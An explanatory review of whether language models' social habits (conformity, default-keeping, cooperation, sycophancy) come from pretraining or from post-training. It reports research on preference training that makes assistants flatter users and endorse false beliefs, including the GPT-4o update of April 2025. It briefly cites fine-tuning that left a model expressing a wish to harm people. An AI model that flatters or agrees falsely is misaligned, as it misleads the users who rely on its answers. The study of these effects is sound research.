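# Pretraining and Post-training as Sources of Social Heuristics in Language Models

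## Social heuristics and the stages of training a language model

A language model is a program that computes how probable each possible next word is, given the text so far. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models that their developers have trained further to act as assistants. In experiments from social psychology and economics, these models show habits familiar from people. They often side with a majority, keep an option preselected for them, cooperate with a partner, and sometimes retaliate against a partner who cheats. These habits could come from the human writing on which every model is first trained, or from the later training that turns the model into an assistant. Their source matters to anyone who wants to change them or to use models in place of people in research.

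### The human habits

Social heuristics are what psychologists call simple rules for acting among other people. Such a rule ignores some of the available information and does not search for the best possible outcome. In *Moral Satisficing*, Gigerenzer (2010) argues that much of what people do in morally weighty situations comes from these rules, and much less from character or from adding up consequences. He offers four as a starting point: do what most of your peers do; divide a resource equally; stick with the default if there is one; and be kind at the first meeting, then copy whatever your partner did last (tit-for-tat).

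The same social heuristic can produce different behaviour in different situations. Only about 12% of Germans have signed an organ donor card, while 99.9% of the French and Austrians count as potential donors. Gigerenzer argues that most people in all three countries follow the same rule, which is to leave the default alone, but their laws set opposite defaults. Tit-for-tat likewise leads to lasting kindness or lasting nastiness, depending on the partner. So the rules are neither good nor bad in themselves, and an observer who sees only kindness cannot tell tit-for-tat from unconditional kindness without changing the situation and seeing whether the behaviour changes. Researchers test language models in the same way, by posing the same question with and without the majority, the default or the cheating partner.

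In Solomon Asch's 1950s experiment, the best known on majorities, a participant had to say aloud which of three lines matched a reference line in length, after hearing a group of his confederates agree on a wrong one. Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, put the error rate of Asch's participants on these trials at 36.8%. They found a similar rate when they repeated the experiment with Swiss students, although it dropped when they paid for correct answers. *Manufacturing Pessimism*, a critique of how social psychology presents its findings, points out that roughly two thirds of the answers in Asch's experiment were independent, even though it is usually cited as showing that people conform. A model that always sided with the majority would conform far more often than Asch's participants did.

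Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein tested the effect of defaults in an online experiment that asked Americans to imagine they had just moved to a new state and had to decide whether to be organ donors. *The Limits of Defaults* (2021) reports that 82% ended up as donors when that was the default, 42% when not donating was the default, and 79% when there was no default. Most people were willing to donate anyway, so the donor default can have moved hardly anyone. Nearly the whole effect came from the default of not donating, which could only be seen by including a group with no default.

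Human cooperation is largely conditional on what others do. In *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001) gave each member of a group of four 20 tokens to keep or put into a common project. Each token in the project paid every member 0.4 tokens, including the contributor, so a selfish player would contribute nothing. Participants filled in a table with their contribution for every possible average contribution by the others. Half of them gave more when the others gave more, and about 30% wrote zero in every row. The study had only 44 participants, but Thöni and Volk (2018), in *Conditional cooperation*, pooled 17 replications with more than 7,000 people and again found that conditional cooperation was the most common pattern.

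Tit-for-tat is a strategy for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect in every round. A player scores more in a round by defecting, whatever the other player does, but two cooperators score more than two defectors. Robert Axelrod ran two computer tournaments of this game and published the results in the early 1980s. Tit-for-tat won both, but Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015) show in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* that its success depended on how Axelrod designed the tournaments.

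People don't follow tit-for-tat strictly. *Individual Strategy Choice in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Backhaus and Breitmoser, 2022) reanalysed 145,000 decisions from 12 experiments. On average, people cooperate with a probability of about 0.9 after both players cooperated, 0.1 after both defected, and 0.3 after only one cooperated. The last figure is about the same for the player who cooperated and the player who defected. A strict tit-for-tat player who had just defected against a cooperative partner would cooperate in the next round, because tit-for-tat copies the partner's last move, but most people in that position defect again.

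### From raw text to assistant

Training begins with pretraining, by far the largest stage. Models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and pretraining adjusts the model's internal numbers, its weights, so that it predicts each token from the ones before it. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) gives the quantity that training maximises as the sum, over all positions *t* in a text, of

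$$\log P_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights, $x_t$ for the token at position *t* and $x_{<t}$ for everything before it. Nothing in the formula refers to truth, helpfulness or good conduct. If people in the training text tend to agree with the last speaker, a model that predicts agreement scores better.

Many developers then add a shorter stage, mid-training, on selected data. *ReMiT* (2026) describes the usual mix as general web text together with code, mathematics and scientific reasoning, and some mixes also contain instructions with answers. For OLMo-2-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) lists 3,896 billion tokens of pretraining, followed by mid-training checkpoints (saved copies of the model) at up to 50 billion additional tokens, a little over one percent of the pretraining total.

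These two stages produce the base model, which is trained only to continue text. Given an exam question, it may well continue with a second one, because exam papers list one question after another. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to the later stages, describes this state as "knowledge without behavior".

Everything after this point goes under the name of post-training. It usually opens with supervised fine-tuning, or SFT, in which the model imitates example answers to instructions. The quantity to maximise is almost the same as before,

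$$\log P_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

summed over the tokens *y* of the answer, with the instruction *x* given. So SFT is still next-token prediction. The difference lies in the text, which now consists of an assistant's replies, and in the scoring, which counts only the reply.

Preference training uses comparisons between answers instead of a single correct text to imitate. In its older form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers to the same prompt, and a second model learns to predict which they will prefer. The language model then writes its own answers, and training shifts it towards the kind that the second model scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the second model and needs less computation. It raises the probability of the better answer in each pair relative to the worse one. Both methods move the model towards answers that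 some judge prefers, and these may include answers that agree with the judge.

The most recent addition is reinforcement learning on tasks that software can check, such as a sum with a known result or a program that must pass its tests. The model makes many attempts, software grades them, and training makes the successful kind more probable. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that its developers chose this over RLHF because every task in their collection had an unambiguous automatic check, so they didn't need a noisy model of human preferences. These checks don't measure social behavior such as politeness, so any effect this stage has on social habits must be indirect.

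Developers run these stages in different orders. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes an open model family built at Swiss public institutions and trained with SFT first, then reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, then preference training with DPO. The Allen Institute's *Olmo 3* (2025) puts preference training before reinforcement learning. A comparison of a model before and after preference training therefore starts from a model that has already had reinforcement learning in the Apertus family, but not in the Olmo family.

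### Testing a model that only continues text

A base model does not reliably answer questions, so experimenters write the test as a document in which the natural next word is the answer. They can then directly read the probability the model gives to each possible next token.

An Asch-like test might give a model a document that states a question with two options, A, which is right, and B, which is wrong. In the next five lines, five named people each answer B. The document then ends with "My answer:". The experimenter reads the next-token probabilities, so the model doesn't have to generate any text. Suppose the probabilities are 0.12 for A and 0.28 for B, with the remaining 0.60 spread over words that are not answers. Dividing by the total for the two answers gives 30% for A and 70% for B. The experimenter then deletes the five people's answers and measures again. If the probabilities are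 now 0.36 for A and 0.04 for B, B's share is 10%, so the majority raised the wrong answer's share from 10% to 70%.

The result depends on details unrelated to social influence. Some models favor the first option or the one labeled A, so a careful experimenter swaps the options and averages the results. If the question is open-ended, the probability of one opinion may be split among several wordings, and the experimenter has to add up the probabilities of all of them.

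Comparing a base model with an assistant adds a harder problem, because assistants normally receive their input inside special markers that separate the user's turn from the model's. Many also write out some reasoning before answering, so their first token shows little about the final answer. An experimenter can give both models the same plain document, which controls for format but takes the assistant out of the format it was trained for. If each model gets its own format instead, any difference between them may come partly from the format.

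### Five verdicts on a habit

Suppose both tests have worked and have measured the strength of some habit in the base model and in the post-trained model trained from the same weights. Five outcomes are worth distinguishing.

| Verdict | Base model | Post-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Inherited | shows the habit | shows it at about the same strength |
| Amplified | shows the habit | shows it more strongly |
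| Weakened | shows the habit | shows it less, or no longer |
| Created | shows no measurable habit | shows the habit |
| Redirected | shows the habit | responds to a different cue, or in the opposite direction |

Redirection is easy to overlook. A base model might follow the majority in a document regardless of who is speaking, while the assistant trained from it might ignore the majority and follow the user. In a test that included only majorities, this change would look like weakening.

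Saying that post-training "created" a habit also means only that the habit was absent beforehand as far as the test could detect. *What Broke & Why* compares reinforcement learning to a sculptor because it reshapes attempts that the model already makes and "cannot reinforce an attempt the model never makes." Fine-tuning on examples has to supply the missing behavior first. But a base model gives at least a little probability to practically any answer, including the conforming one. A larger experiment might therefore show that a habit classed as created in a small one was already faintly present and that post-training amplified it.

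The five verdicts deliberately don't refer to people, because a habit of the base model need not be a human habit. For example, suppose that people who take the invented test above choose the wrong answer 35% of the time when the five others have chosen it. The base model does so 70% of the time, and the post-trained model 40%.

Post-training weakened the model's conformity, lowering the rate from 70% to 40% and bringing it closer to the human rate of 35%. Somebody who tests only people and the assistant will miss this change and probably conclude that the assistant picked up human conformity from human writing. Comparing only the two models shows the drop, but without the human figure, a researcher could wrongly conclude that post-training made the model less like a person.

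The three numbers would also fit a base model that is copying a pattern and not responding to peers at all. Its document contains five lines ending in B, and in all kinds of text, even a spreadsheet column, a sixth line after five like that tends to end in B too. If the model is copying the pattern, post-training reduced that tendency, and the resulting rate is close to the human one by coincidence. The experimenter can check by keeping the five Bs and removing the people. If the base model still chooses B 70% of the time, its behavior shouldn't be called conformity.

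Comparing a model's conformity with people's requires a human figure from people who took the same test. Asch's 36.8% is a poor general baseline, because Franzen and Mader cite an average of 25% across 44 strict replications. A model at 30% would look less conformist than people by Asch's figure but more conformist by the replication average.

A researcher who can study only the released assistant has nothing to compare the 40% with, and that figure is compatible with every row of the table. Resemblance to people doesn't show which stage produced a habit either. People write many of the example answers used in SFT, and people's preferences steer RLHF, so human habits can also enter the model after pretraining. Asking the assistant is not much use. Gigerenzer advises against relying on verbal reports alone even for human subjects, who are often unaware of the heuristics they follow, and a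 model's account of where its habits came from deserves at least as much caution.

A study therefore needs at least a base model and a post-trained version of it, and preferably a copy saved after each stage. Outsiders have neither for the most capable models, which, as Xu and colleagues note, are accessible only through proprietary interfaces. Most of the evidence therefore has to come from open models. Apertus 1.5 is unusually convenient because it has separate releases of the base model and of the versions after each of SFT, reinforcement learning and DPO.

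Even when a base model and an SFT model are both published, the SFT model may have been trained from a different parent, so some of the difference between the two may date from before fine-tuning. *Coopshift* (2026), a study of cooperation, assembled 21 checkpoints, with a base model, an SFT model and a later "aligned" model from each of seven families. InternLM2 had two candidate base models, and the study used the one that was the SFT model's actual parent. The other had gone through additional pretraining. For SmolLM2, the study tested the published base model, but the SFT model's documentation names a different parent.

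## How imitation and reward could each produce a social habit

Researchers explain the social habits of assistants in two main ways. In the imitation account, a model learns the habits of the people whose writing it predicts, and post-training mostly determines which kind of person it keeps imitating. In the reward account, a habit grows because raters, or software standing in for them, give higher scores to answers that show it. Both accounts could be true of the same habit at different stages, and their mathematics partly overlaps.

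### Learning to predict many kinds of people

Most pretraining text comes from people, so predicting it well means predicting what people do. Suppose four members of a web forum have agreed on an answer. A shy newcomer will probably go along with them, but a member who often disagrees with the group probably won't. A model that predicts both responses correctly scores better than one that predicts the same response from everyone. Pretraining therefore favors learning the whole range of social habits and the cues that show who has which habit.

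People who hold this view call the model a simulator and the characters in its text simulacra. They compare the model to the laws of physics, which govern a chess player's movements but have no goal of winning the game. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) illustrates the idea with the game of 20 questions. A person answering the questions picks an object and sticks with it, while a chatbot gives answers that fit its earlier ones without ever picking an object. Each answer rules out some of the remaining objects. The paper similarly treats the chatbot's own character as a set of possible roles that the conversation gradually narrows.

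If that is right, a base model's level of conformity depends on the character it is imitating, such as a newcomer or a contrarian. An experimenter who measures 70% conformity would then be measuring the mixture of characters that the test document suggests.

In *The Persona Selection Model* (2026), Marks, Lindsey and Olah, writing for Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, apply the idea to assistants. They credit the basic idea to earlier writers, including the essayist janus in 2022. In their view, a chatbot's user is dealing with a character called the Assistant, much as a reader deals with a character in a novel, and post-training refines that character.

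*The Persona Selection Model* describes this in terms of probability. Pretraining leaves the model with a distribution over personas, including many hypotheses about the Assistant, such as that it is helpful, rude, or manipulative. Each post-training example is then evidence that shifts weight toward the hypotheses under which the Assistant's answer was more likely.

Here is an example, with invented numbers, of how this could change a social habit. Suppose 20% of the weight is on deferential characters, who agree with a mistaken user 80% of the time, and 80% is on independent characters, who agree 5% of the time. The model then agrees in 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 20% of cases. Next, the model trains on one example in which the Assistant agrees with a mistaken user. Deferential characters account for 16 of the 20 percentage points of agreement, so by Bayes' rule their weight rises to 80%,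 and the agreement rate rises to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 65%.

Suppose also that deferential characters keep a preselected default 90% of the time and independent ones 40%. The model's rate of keeping defaults then rises from 50% to 80%, although the training example had nothing to do with defaults. A single example changes a model much less in real training, but this kind of spillover distinguishes the persona idea.

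Marks and colleagues point to several experiments in which training a model on a narrow behavior also changed its behavior elsewhere. A model trained to write insecure code in reply to ordinary requests also expressed a desire to harm people. Another, trained to use archaic names for birds, claimed that the United States has 38 states, as if it were the 19th century. When researchers changed the prompts so that the user explicitly asked for insecure code, the wider misbehavior did not appear. This fits the idea that the model learns a persona from its training examples, since writing insecure code on request doesn't suggest bad character.

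Marks and colleagues also cite evidence from inside the models. Templeton and colleagues found in 2024 that certain patterns of internal activity are strong on pretraining text in which people behave sycophantically, and that injecting those patterns makes the Assistant sycophantic too. So the Assistant's flattery draws at least partly on what the model learned from human flattery. The experiment doesn't show how often the Assistant would flatter without the injection, or which stage of training set that rate. Marks and colleagues also caution that current methods may find patterns left over from pretraining more easily than patterns that post-training built from scratch.

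Anthropic's *Persona selection model*, a summary for general readers, calls human-like behavior the default and says the company wouldn't know how to train an assistant that lacked it.

Researchers disagree about how much post-training can add to what a model already has. The superficial alignment hypothesis, proposed in 2023, holds that a model acquires almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that alignment training teaches it little more than which style and format to use with people. Marks and colleagues discuss a similar view, that post-training only draws out existing abilities, and find the evidence mixed. In one experiment they cite, models struggled to learn encryption schemes that are uncommon in pretraining data. In another, small models fine-tuned on hard chess puzzles seem to have learned to solve them from scratch.

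Solving chess puzzles takes skills that a base model lacks, but agreeing with a user does not. The hypothesis is therefore more plausible for social habits than for abilities. However, it does not predict how often a model will agree.

### What a reward does to a starting model

Preference training by RLHF pursues two aims at once. It raises the average score of the model's answers, and it subtracts a penalty for moving away from the starting model, which keeps the model from drifting into odd text that happens to score well. If training balanced these aims perfectly, the result would be

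$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Here *x* is the prompt and *y* is one possible answer. $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the starting model, or reference model, gives that answer, and $\pi^*(y \mid x)$ is its probability after training. The reward $r(x,y)$ is the answer's score from the reward model, which predicts raters' preferences. β sets the weight of the penalty, so a smaller β means stronger pressure from the reward. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", and dividing each product by the total for all answers makes the probabilities add up to 1. DPO is designed to reach the same optimum.

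Suppose a model agrees with a mistaken user 20% of the time, every agreeing answer gets a reward 1 higher than every other answer, and β is 0.5. The odds of agreement start at 20 to 80, or 0.25. Training multiplies them by exp(1/0.5), about 7.4, which gives odds of 1.85, or a probability of about 65%. If the model starts out agreeing only once in a million times, the same training raises that to about seven in a million, which is still too rare to detect with a test of ordinary size.

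The table gives the result for other starting rates, and for a reward that favors correcting the user by the same amount.

| Agreement before training | After, if the reward favors agreement by 1 | After, if it favors correction by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 7 in a million | 0.1 in a million |
| 1% | 7% | 0.1% |
| 20% | 65% | 3% |
| 50% | 88% | 12% |
| 80% | 97% | 35% |

So a reward amplifies or weakens answers the model already gives, and does little for an answer that is extremely rare. How rare the answer must be depends on the pressure. With β = 0.1 instead of 0.5, the multiplier is about 22,000, and a habit that starts in one of every thousand answers ends up in 96% of them. A researcher who had tested the starting model on 200 questions would probably conclude that the reward had created the habit.

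Actual training can also make a habit rarer or more common than the formula predicts. A model that writes eight answers to each of 30,000 prompts will most likely never show a one-in-a-million habit, so the reward has no examples of it to reinforce. But SFT may have raised a rare habit to a few percent before reward training starts. Repeated rounds can also make a habit much more common. If each round starts from the model the last one produced, seven rounds like the one in the example would raise the one-in-a-million habit to about 55%.

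The most important difference here between the formula and a real model is that a real model uses one set of weights for all prompts, so what it learns on some prompts carries over to others. The formula treats each prompt separately, so rewarding agreement on geography questions doesn't change the answers to any other questions.

The invented examples with deferential characters and with a reward both raise agreement from 20% to 65%, so measuring agreement before and after training cannot distinguish the two accounts. Both calculations also multiply starting probabilities by a factor and then rescale, which the persona calculation does through Bayes' rule. But the persona calculation multiplies the weights of whole characters, so default acceptance rises along with agreement, while the reward formula multiplies only the probabilities of answers that somebody scored. To separate the accounts,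 an experimenter has to measure habits that the training did not target.

### From raters' choices to a more agreeable model

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use the formula to work out when preference training makes a model more sycophantic. (Their β is the inverse of the one above, so a large value means strong pressure.) They look at prompts in which the user conveys a false belief, and sort the possible answers into those that endorse the belief and those that don't.

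For one such prompt, let *p* be the starting probability of an agreeing answer. Let $m_1$ be the average of exp(*r*/β) over the agreeing answers and $m_0$ the same average over the rest, with each answer weighted by how likely the starting model is to write it. Then

$$\text{change in agreement} = \frac{p(1-p)\,(m_1-m_0)}{p\,m_1+(1-p)\,m_0}$$

In the worked example, *p* is 0.2, $m_1$ is 7.39 and $m_0$ is 1, so the formula gives a rise of 0.45, from 20% to 65%. Every factor except $m_1-m_0$ is positive, so agreement rises exactly when $m_1$ is larger than $m_0$. The factor *p*(1 − *p*) is greatest when the starting model agrees half the time, and it is close to zero when the model nearly always gives the same kind of answer. The reward therefore has little to amplify when a model almost always gives the same answer to a factual question, whatever the user believes.

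Under weak pressure, agreement rises if agreeing answers score higher on average. Under strong pressure, a few very high scores can determine the result, and the paper constructs a case in which they reverse the direction. For example, suppose every agreeing answer scores 1, while 95% of the corrections score 0 and the remaining 5% score 5. The corrections average only 0.25, so weak pressure increases agreement. At β = 1, however, $m_0$ is about 8.4 and $m_1$ only 2.7, so training reduces agreement. Average ratings are therefore not always enough to predict what a heavily trained model will do.

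The same logic applies to best-of-*N* sampling, which does not change the model's weights. The model writes *N* answers, and a reward model picks the one with the highest score. Agreement increases if agreeing answers are overrepresented among high-scoring answers, and a larger *N* more strongly favors the answers with the very highest scores.

Shapira and colleagues trace the reward back to the raters. Reward models commonly assume the Bradley-Terry model, in which the difference between two answers' rewards determines how often raters prefer one to the other. A difference of 0 means an even split, and a difference of 1 means that raters prefer the higher-reward answer 73% of the time. Only comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one can raise one group's rewards above the other's. For each such pair, they calculate the logarithm of the odds that the agreeing answer wins,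 then average the results. If raters' choices fit the Bradley-Terry model, this average equals the gap in mean reward, so its sign determines whether agreement grows under weak pressure.

Training on raters' choices may not increase agreement, even when raters choose it more often than not. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers each beat a correction 60% of the time, but the tenth wins only 1% of the time. Agreement then wins 54% of all comparisons, but its average log-odds of winning are slightly negative, at about −0.09, because the rare heavy defeats outweigh the many narrow wins. The learned reward therefore favours correction on average.

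These results assume unlimited comparison data, a reward model flexible enough to represent any scoring, and training that reaches the exact optimum. For cases where raters' choices don't fit the Bradley-Terry model, Shapira and colleagues prove a weaker result, that a bias towards agreement still gives agreement the higher average reward if the bias is large compared with the reward model's error.

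To find out how often real reward models favor agreement with the user, they added a user's doubt or wrong guess to factual questions. For each prompt, they had a model write 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them all with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts, and this share was similar for three reward models of very different sizes.

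The reward favored false answers on many prompts, though it favored correction on the majority. The paper also acknowledges a flaw in the test. One instruction told the model to support the user and another told it to put accuracy first, so the two sets of answers differ in tone, and some of the measured gap may reflect a preference for an encouraging style.

Shapira and colleagues then let a reward model choose the best of *N* answers. As *N* grew, sycophancy rose on prompts where the reward favored agreement and fell on the others, as the theory predicts. They also compared a published SFT model with a published version trained with reinforcement learning, and found the second more sycophantic overall. This is weaker evidence, because the effect of the reward's bias can't be separated from the effects of everything else in that training run. Neither test used a model that had only been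 pretrained. The paper uses "base" for whatever model the reward training starts from, and in the experiments that model had already learned to follow instructions.

The paper also derives a remedy, which is to subtract a fixed amount λ from the reward of any answer that endorses a false belief. The amount that just stops agreement from rising on a given prompt is

$$\lambda = \max\left(0,\ \beta \ln\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right)$$

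In the worked example this is 0.5 × ln 7.39 = 1, which cancels the reward gap and leaves agreement at 20%. Among trained models that agree no more than the starting model, this one is closest to the model that uncorrected training would have produced, so it should keep most of the other behavior learned from the reward. Calculating a separate λ for every prompt would take too much compute, and Shapira and colleagues also give a version with one λ for all prompts.

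The correction only prevents sycophancy from increasing, so a model that pretraining or SFT has already made sycophantic stays that way. The correction also requires a reliable detector of agreement during training. Agreement is hard to detect when users only hint at their beliefs, and a model trained against the detector may learn to exploit its mistakes. Shapira and colleagues did not test the correction, but they cite Papadatos and Freedman, who in 2024 subtracted a similar penalty and found less sycophancy under best-of-*N* sampling.

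### Whether raters favor agreement

This depends on whether raters prefer agreement. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) provides the older evidence. It uses 15,000 pairs of answers from a public Anthropic dataset in which crowdworkers had marked the more helpful answer. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's views. A statistical model using these features predicted the crowdworkers' choices correctly on 71.3% of new pairs, about as often as a far larger reward model trained on the same data.

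Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of a win, though not always the top one. Truthfulness also helped. No single feature changed the chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points.

Whether six points is negligible depends on β. In the Bradley-Terry model, winning 56% of the time corresponds to a reward gap of 0.24. At β = 0.5, that gap raises a model's rate of agreement from 20% to 29%, well short of the 65% in the worked example. At β = 0.1, it raises the rate to 74%. So a mild preference among raters can become a strong habit in the model if β is low enough.

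Sharma and colleagues also tested the reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2, comparing its scores for persuasive sycophantic answers and true ones on 266 common misconceptions. When the true answer only corrected the user without explaining the mistake, the reward model scored the sycophantic answer higher 95% of the time. It usually scored a true answer higher if that answer explained the mistake, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer still won 45% of the time. Human raters also tended to prefer the explained correction, though less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The test was deliberately severe, because each sycophantic answer was the best of 4,096 attempts. It shows that this reward model could score a well-written falsehood above a true answer, but it doesn't measure how often such falsehoods came up in training.

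The reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy in practice. When it picked the best of up to 32 answers from an earlier Claude model, the chosen answers repeated users' mistakes about who wrote a poem less often. The same kind of sycophancy increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning. The starting models and prompts differed, and according to the analysis by Shapira and colleagues, both can affect whether sycophancy increases or decreases. Claude 2 was also sycophantic before reinforcement learning, so Sharma and colleagues think that pretraining and SFT contributed too.

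Users are often right, so agreement isn't always a fault. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used a language model to judge how far each answer in three preference datasets agreed with the user and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. The datasets were HH-RLHF, which Sharma and colleagues had used; Chatbot Arena, which collects votes from the public; and Community Alignment, which has raters in five countries.

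| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

Raters in all three datasets slightly prefer responses that agree with the user, and the 2023 result came from the dataset with the largest gap. Some of this preference is justified, since the gap was about 14 points in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena when the user made a valid factual claim. Invalid claims about morals or relationships are a better test of unwarranted agreement, and for these the gap was +23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, +3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment.

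Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, because people tend to reward answers that repeat their own mistakes. The high figure for Chatbot Arena, where visitors vote on answers to their own questions, fits this conjecture. But the datasets differ in many other respects, and nobody has yet isolated the effect of this one.

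Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that a dataset full of valid claims may reward agreement for good reasons and still teach a model to agree more generally. The formula would not capture this carryover between prompts. They did not train a model on the three datasets, so they have not shown that this happens.

They ran a training experiment with automated judges. They picked 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that seemed likely to make a judge favor sycophancy, and had a language model write scoring rules for each. Their instructions to the model didn't mention sycophancy, yet the rules for supportiveness penalized answers that challenge the user's position. For each value, they trained one copy of a small assistant, Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, with rules that emphasized the value and another with rules that suppressed it. After 1,000 steps, the copies trained to emphasize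 the values agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of cases on average, compared with 36.9% for those trained to suppress them. Training with a neutral judge resulted in a rate of 37.9%.

The gap had grown steadily, from 0.3 points at step 10 to 3 points at the end, and was in the same direction for all 20 values. So the content of a reward can raise or lower sycophancy, even when nobody intends it to. With 20 values picked at random, however, the effects went in both directions. Most of the model's sycophancy was there before this training and remained after it, whichever rules the judge applied.

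### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In the best-known case, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model it then used in ChatGPT, on April 24 and 25, 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company began withdrawing the update on April 28.

OpenAI trains its updates with several reward signals, and for this GPT‑4o update it added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The update did well on standard evaluations, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI's launch checks included no test for sycophancy, and the company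 released the update. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter OpenAI statement, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

The episode partly supports the reward account, because a few changes in what OpenAI describes as new post-training made the assistant noticeably more sycophantic within a single release. The phrase about holding sycophancy in check also implies that rewards can restrain a habit as well as strengthen it. But the company changed several things at once, called its explanation an early assessment and published no measurements, so it is unclear how much the thumbs-up signal contributed. The episode also doesn't show how sycophantic the base model was.

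The episode also fits the persona account. Training on answers that users like may have made the model more likely to play a flattering character. Marks and colleagues describe another possibility that draws on both accounts. A model trained to keep users engaged might develop a simple mechanism that selects whichever persona each user finds engaging. Reward would shape how the model chooses among personas that each behave like a character from human text.

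### What to look for in the experiments

If the imitation account is right, base models should already show a habit in documents where people would show it, and its strength should depend on who those people are. For example, a base model should follow five experts more than five strangers, unless it is merely copying a repeated answer letter. The reward account requires only that a base model show some of the habit, which training can then strengthen.

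The reward account is more specific about which answers should change. A given reward gap shifts the log-odds of an answer by the same amount whatever its starting probability. The change in percentage points should therefore be large when that probability is near 50% and close to zero when it is near 0% or 100%. An average over all questions hides this difference, so a study should report the model's probability for each answer before training.

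Timing should also help distinguish these explanations. A habit that comes from reward should grow during preference training, and grow further under stronger training pressure, in the direction raters favor. Persona selection can begin earlier, because the example answers in SFT already give evidence about what sort of character the Assistant is. However, a jump at SFT is ambiguous, because the model may have picked a character it knew from pretraining or copied agreeable answers directly from the examples.

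Retaliation and default acceptance are useful test cases because raters probably score few answers that involve either. Rewarding pleasant conversation does not directly train a model to forgive a partner who defects in a prisoner's dilemma, but a helpful and patient character would forgive. If ordinary assistant training changes how models play such games, that is evidence for persona selection, or at least for carryover from one kind of prompt to another.

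Researchers can also change the training data. If they train one copy of a model on preferences that favor agreement and another on preferences that favor correction, the first should agree more and the second should correct more under either account. Researchers would have to compare the copies' other habits to tell whether a whole character had changed. Changing the pretraining text tests imitation more directly. Marks and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Tice and colleagues, who added descriptions of well-behaved or badly behaved AI systems to pretraining data and found that the finished assistants behaved correspondingly better or worse.

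Testing both models on the same plain document can mislead, because an assistant may stop playing the Assistant when its input doesn't look like a conversation. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat markers, it continued the text as if the request were part of a data file, as a base model might, instead of writing the poem. An experimenter could therefore find the base model's habits in the assistant and wrongly conclude that post-training had changed nothing.

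Post-training can also change what a model predicts for the user's words. In another test, a user announces a coin flip that will decide between a harmless task and a harmful one, and the model has to continue the user's sentence. In one version, Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued with the side that led to the harmless task 88% of the time and with the other side 1%. Its base model typically gave each side a probability of around 50%.

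## Conformity to a majority in base and post-trained models

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Conformity in Large Language Models*, gave an Asch-like test to the base and instruct (released assistant) versions of four open models: Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B-v0.3, Qwen2-7B and Gemma-2-9B. In all four families, the instruct model conformed less than its base model. If assistants sided with majorities because raters taught them to be agreeable, the base models should have conformed less.

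### The matched-pair experiment

Each model first answered a question alone. The same question then appeared in the transcript of a group experiment, where the model answered last, after one to nine confederates had all given the same answer. Four of the datasets had right answers: MMLU (a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects) and sets of common-sense questions, factual trivia and counting tasks. For these, the researchers kept only questions that the model had answered correctly alone, and the confederates gave a wrong answer. They kept every question from two sets of political and opinion questions, where the confederates took a different position from the model's.

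For a group of *p* participants, counting the model, they defined a conformity level and a resistance level:

$$CL_p = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i} \mathbf{1}(\hat{a}_i = c_i), \qquad RL_p = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i} \mathbf{1}(\hat{a}_i = a_i^o)$$

Here *S* is the set of questions, $c_i$ is the confederates' answer to question *i*, $a_i^o$ is the model's answer when alone, and $\hat{a}_i$ is its answer in the group. $CL_p$ is the share of questions on which the model gives the group's answer, and $RL_p$ is the share on which it keeps the answer it gave alone. The two may not add up to 100%, because a model can switch to a third answer, as Llama-3-8B-Instruct often did on the trivia and counting questions. Its conformity rose with group size on all six datasets.

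The comparison of base and instruct models used MMLU. Instruction tuning greatly reduced conformity in Llama-3 and Gemma-2, but only slightly in Mistral and Qwen2, whose base models already conformed little. In a side experiment, a single user suggested a wrong answer to a trivia question. Base Llama-3-8B adopted the wrong answer 63.2% of the time, compared with 25.2% for its instruct version.

By the five verdicts set out earlier, post-training weakened conformity. The models already conformed to the majority after pretraining, and any preference raters had for agreement did not raise conformity above the base models' level in these four families.

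The example prompts have no chat markers, even for an instruct model, so the base and post-trained versions probably receive the same plain document. The test may therefore understate the effect of post-training.

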